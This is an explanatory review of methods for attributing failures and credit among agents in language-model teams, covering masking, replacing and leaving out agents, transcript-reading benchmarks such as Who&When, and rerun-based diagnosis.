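Language-model agents often work as a team with one goal, such as answering a question or fixing a bug. Their payoffs are then identical, so nobody has to weigh one agent's points against another's or decide whether a repair can be allowed to leave an agent worse off. The Pareto frontier is a single best value, and the lost surplus Δ equals the Pareto gap G. If a team scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer to a solvable question loses 1.

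To work out which agent caused the loss, developers can remove an agent and see what changes, or read the transcript (the log of everything the agents wrote and did) and judge where the team went wrong.

### Hiding an agent's work

*Who Deserves the Reward?*, a paper from 2026, introduces SHARP, a method for training teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers search the web or run code. To calculate a worker's credit, SHARP masks the worker's part of the record, lets the planner answer without it, and compares the two answers:

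credit = accuracy with the worker's output − accuracy without it

Each answer is either right or wrong, so the credit is 1, 0 or −1.

One question asked what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A worker found 92%, and the planner answered correctly. Without the worker's result, the planner relied on memory and answered 85%, so the worker's credit was 1.

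Another question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not exist yet. Without this information, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful, presumably because the answer key named that party. But the worker was right about the history, so the key seems to be wrong. A removal test can misjudge an agent when the answers are scored against a faulty key.

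When SHARP used these credits in training, the proportion of harmful workers fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the proportion of useful ones rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. SHARP's accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, was 50.76%, compared with 47.00% for a similar method that gave every agent the same reward.

SHARP gave the remaining 83% of workers zero credit, but some of them may have been useful. It masks one worker at a time, so two workers who find the same fact both get zero, as the vaccine makers did. Its credit therefore only approximates the Shapley value.

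SHARP never masks the planner. It gives the planner credit proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero. A planner that assigns a harmful subtask therefore gets the same credit as one that assigns a useless subtask.

### Replacing an agent with a random one

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) replaces an agent with a baseline policy that acts at random. The agents in its experiments follow simple rules, but the same test would work for language models.

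In one test, two agents cross a small grid and earn a bonus if they reach their goals at the same time. They score 7.69 on average. The score falls to 2.82 if agent 1 acts at random and to 2.36 if agent 2 does, so their contributions are 4.87 and 5.33. Weinberg gives the same figures as the agents' Shapley values. But elsewhere the paper gives 4.20 and 5.80 as the effects of replacing each agent alone, so the exact split is uncertain.

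A random agent is a low standard, like the default actions in the StarCraft II experiments, so the test can detect a shortfall only if an agent does worse than random. This happened in a predator-prey chase, where replacing one of the two predators with a random agent raised the score from 0 to 8.33.

### Leaving an agent out

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, calculate agents' Shapley values by varying which agents take part. Their team is four Qwen3 language models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each task, every model proposes a plan and all four models score the plans. The plan with the best balance of expected quality and cost provisionally wins. Models cheaper than the provisional winner can then revise their plans after seeing which plans won and lost earlier auctions. The model with the final winning plan does the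 task.

A model that is left out cannot propose plans, score them or add to this memory. The next table gives each model's share of the team's accuracy on the hardest coding tasks, which take human experts between 12.5 and 60 minutes.

| | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.0% | 9.6% | 24.6% | 65.8% | 24.1% |
| With memory | 9.3% | 26.5% | 33.8% | 30.4% | 26.1% |

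Memory more than halved the largest model's Shapley share, although that model was no worse than before and the team solved slightly more tasks. The share probably fell because memory made the smaller models better substitutes for the largest one. An agent can therefore have a low Shapley share because its teammates are good.

### Three meanings of "without this agent"

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, describe a way to run removal tests but have not tried it. They would replay the original run up to the removed agent's first turn. The other agents would then continue while the removed agent did nothing, passed on masked output or followed a fixed reference model. Their example is a team with a planner, a database agent and an analyst.

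Suppose the database agent retrieves last year's sales instead of this year's, and the analyst reports the wrong figure. The result of a removal test may depend on what counts as removing the database agent.

| Test | What might happen | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the agent's output | The analyst sees that a figure is missing and guesses | Wrong |
| Leave the agent out from the start | The planner has the analyst look up the published accounts | Right |
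| Replace it with a random agent | The analyst gets a meaningless figure | Wrong |
| Replace it with a better database agent | The analyst gets this year's figure | Right |

The database agent made the difference in two of these tests but not in the other two.

Masking changes only what the other agents see, and they may notice the gap. In the question about 1931, the planner's written reasoning mentioned that the tool's response was masked. Masking also does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world. If the database agent had deleted a table, hiding its messages would not restore the table. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore separates the effect of what an agent is shown from the total effect of an event. To measure the total effect, an evaluator has to restart the run from before the event.

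Removing an agent works as a test in the auction because any one of the four models can do a task alone. With a pair, the result is often undefined, because a negotiation needs two parties. If we count it as "no deal", with a joint surplus of zero, then each agent is worth nothing alone, and the Shapley value gives each of them half of whatever surplus they reached together, even if one was stubborn and the other helpful.

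Masking all of one negotiator's messages has much the same effect as removing the negotiator, since its partner then has no offers to answer. Replacing the negotiator always leaves two parties, so replacement is the most useful of the three tests for pairs, but the evaluator has to choose the reference policy.

### Reading the transcript

Rerunning a team can be slow and expensive, so developers often ask a person or a language model to find the mistake in the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark, which tests how well language models do this. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams. For each failure, experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

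The researchers had a model read a log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, and by repeatedly halving the section left to search. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

The benchmark defines the decisive step by what would have happened after a correction, but the experts identified it by reading the transcripts. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, so even a perfect method might not match every label.

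The definition also works badly for shared failures. If both agents had to act differently for the run to succeed, no single correction would have been enough, so there is no decisive step. If either agent could have saved the run alone, the definition selects whichever had the earlier chance. In the example of the unconfirmed booking, it would attribute the whole loss to the assistant that acted first.

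Later benchmarks create failures whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run up to some step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue, which produced 12,326 failures. *AgenTracer* uses inserted errors and replays to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find mistakes. On the original Who&When, this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%.

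Inserted errors can leave clues that natural ones do not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the eight text-based systems in *Who&When Pro*, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error. A model could learn to find the error by looking for where the reasoning stops, without understanding the mistake.

A judge can also seem to detect errors when it flags correct runs as often as faulty ones. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into a simulated support desk's correct runs and showed a language model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault, the reply was the same as in the correct run, so the model could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type, and it flagged the correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi had the same model check every step, it caught all the faults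 of these types and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. The result is strong, but a support desk with fixed rules is much easier to check than an open-ended task.

### Rerunning from a corrected step

Several methods from 2026 test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and rerunning the rest of the episode. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several small corrections to a step. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success.

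This rule can mistake luck for a repair, because language-model agents often act differently each time they run. Suppose rerunning a failed episode from some step, without correcting anything, succeeds 30% of the time. Five useless corrections would then have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Another method, DoVer, accepts a correction if it succeeds in two of three reruns, which a useless correction would do 22% of the time. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that many apparent repairs succeed by chance, so it compares each repair with reruns that correct nothing.

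*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns the agent's choice at the suspected step several times and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. It also offers a Shapley calculation for steps whose effects interact. Its reference policy is the agent's own usual behaviour, whereas *CausalFlow* uses a correction suggested by a language model. The method has so far been tested on two artificial models whose causes were known in advance.

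An evaluator should also be careful about inferring a cause from a successful repair. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if its recommended repair works in a rerun, but notes that the repaired step need not be the earliest cause. If an analyst could have caught the database agent's mistake, correcting the analyst's step would also make the run succeed.

### How well the two approaches agree

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, though they studied a single coding agent, not a team. They restarted failed runs from many intermediate steps and measured how often the agent went on to succeed. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 50% at the start of a task, 40% after step 10, 10% after step 11 and 0% at the end. Step 11 accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points lost, or 60%, and is the decisive step.

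The researchers did this for 47 failures and asked four language models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each log. The models marked a step 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

| Where the marked step fell | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop in the chance of success | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, while the run might still have succeeded | 45 |
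| After the run was almost certainly lost | 43 |

For 66% of the labels, the measured chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Small drops are easy to miss, since many of these estimates came from only 16 reruns on each side of the step. A human annotator's labels did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps the researchers checked. The two GPT-6 models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

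Some of this disagreement comes from using different reference policies. A reader compares a step with the correct one, while reruns measure it against what the agent usually does. Suppose an agent always misreads a certain file but recovers half the time. Its chance of success is 50% both before and after the misreading, so the reruns show no drop. A reader would mark the misreading as a mistake, and correcting it might raise the chance of success to 90%. The study therefore shows that readers are bad at finding where a run went worse than usual, but correcting the steps they marked might still help.

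The measurements were clearly better than a model's labels for deciding when to give up on a run. Abandoning a run at the point the measurements indicated and starting over with the remaining steps raised expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the point a model labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

An evaluator could use the same measurements to divide a team's loss among its agents by adding up the drops in the team's chance of success at each agent's steps. But an agent that made the same mistake in every run would get no share of the loss for it, because the team's chance of success would already be low before that agent acted. To find such a mistake, the evaluator would have to replace the agent with a better one.

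Reruns also take a lot of computation and can fail to reproduce the original run. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 reruns per failure, while a model can read a log once. They kept only the 70 of 94 runs that they could reproduce exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulation in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored them, and compared what happened next with the original run. The restored runs diverged in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. Restored copies had agreed perfectly with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

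For a pair with separate goals, reruns can also test how much one agent's behaviour depends on its history with the other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment with repeated social dilemmas in which researchers replaced most of the record of 80 earlier rounds with invented rounds of cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. Someone reading only the original transcript might have mistaken that model for a habitual defector.
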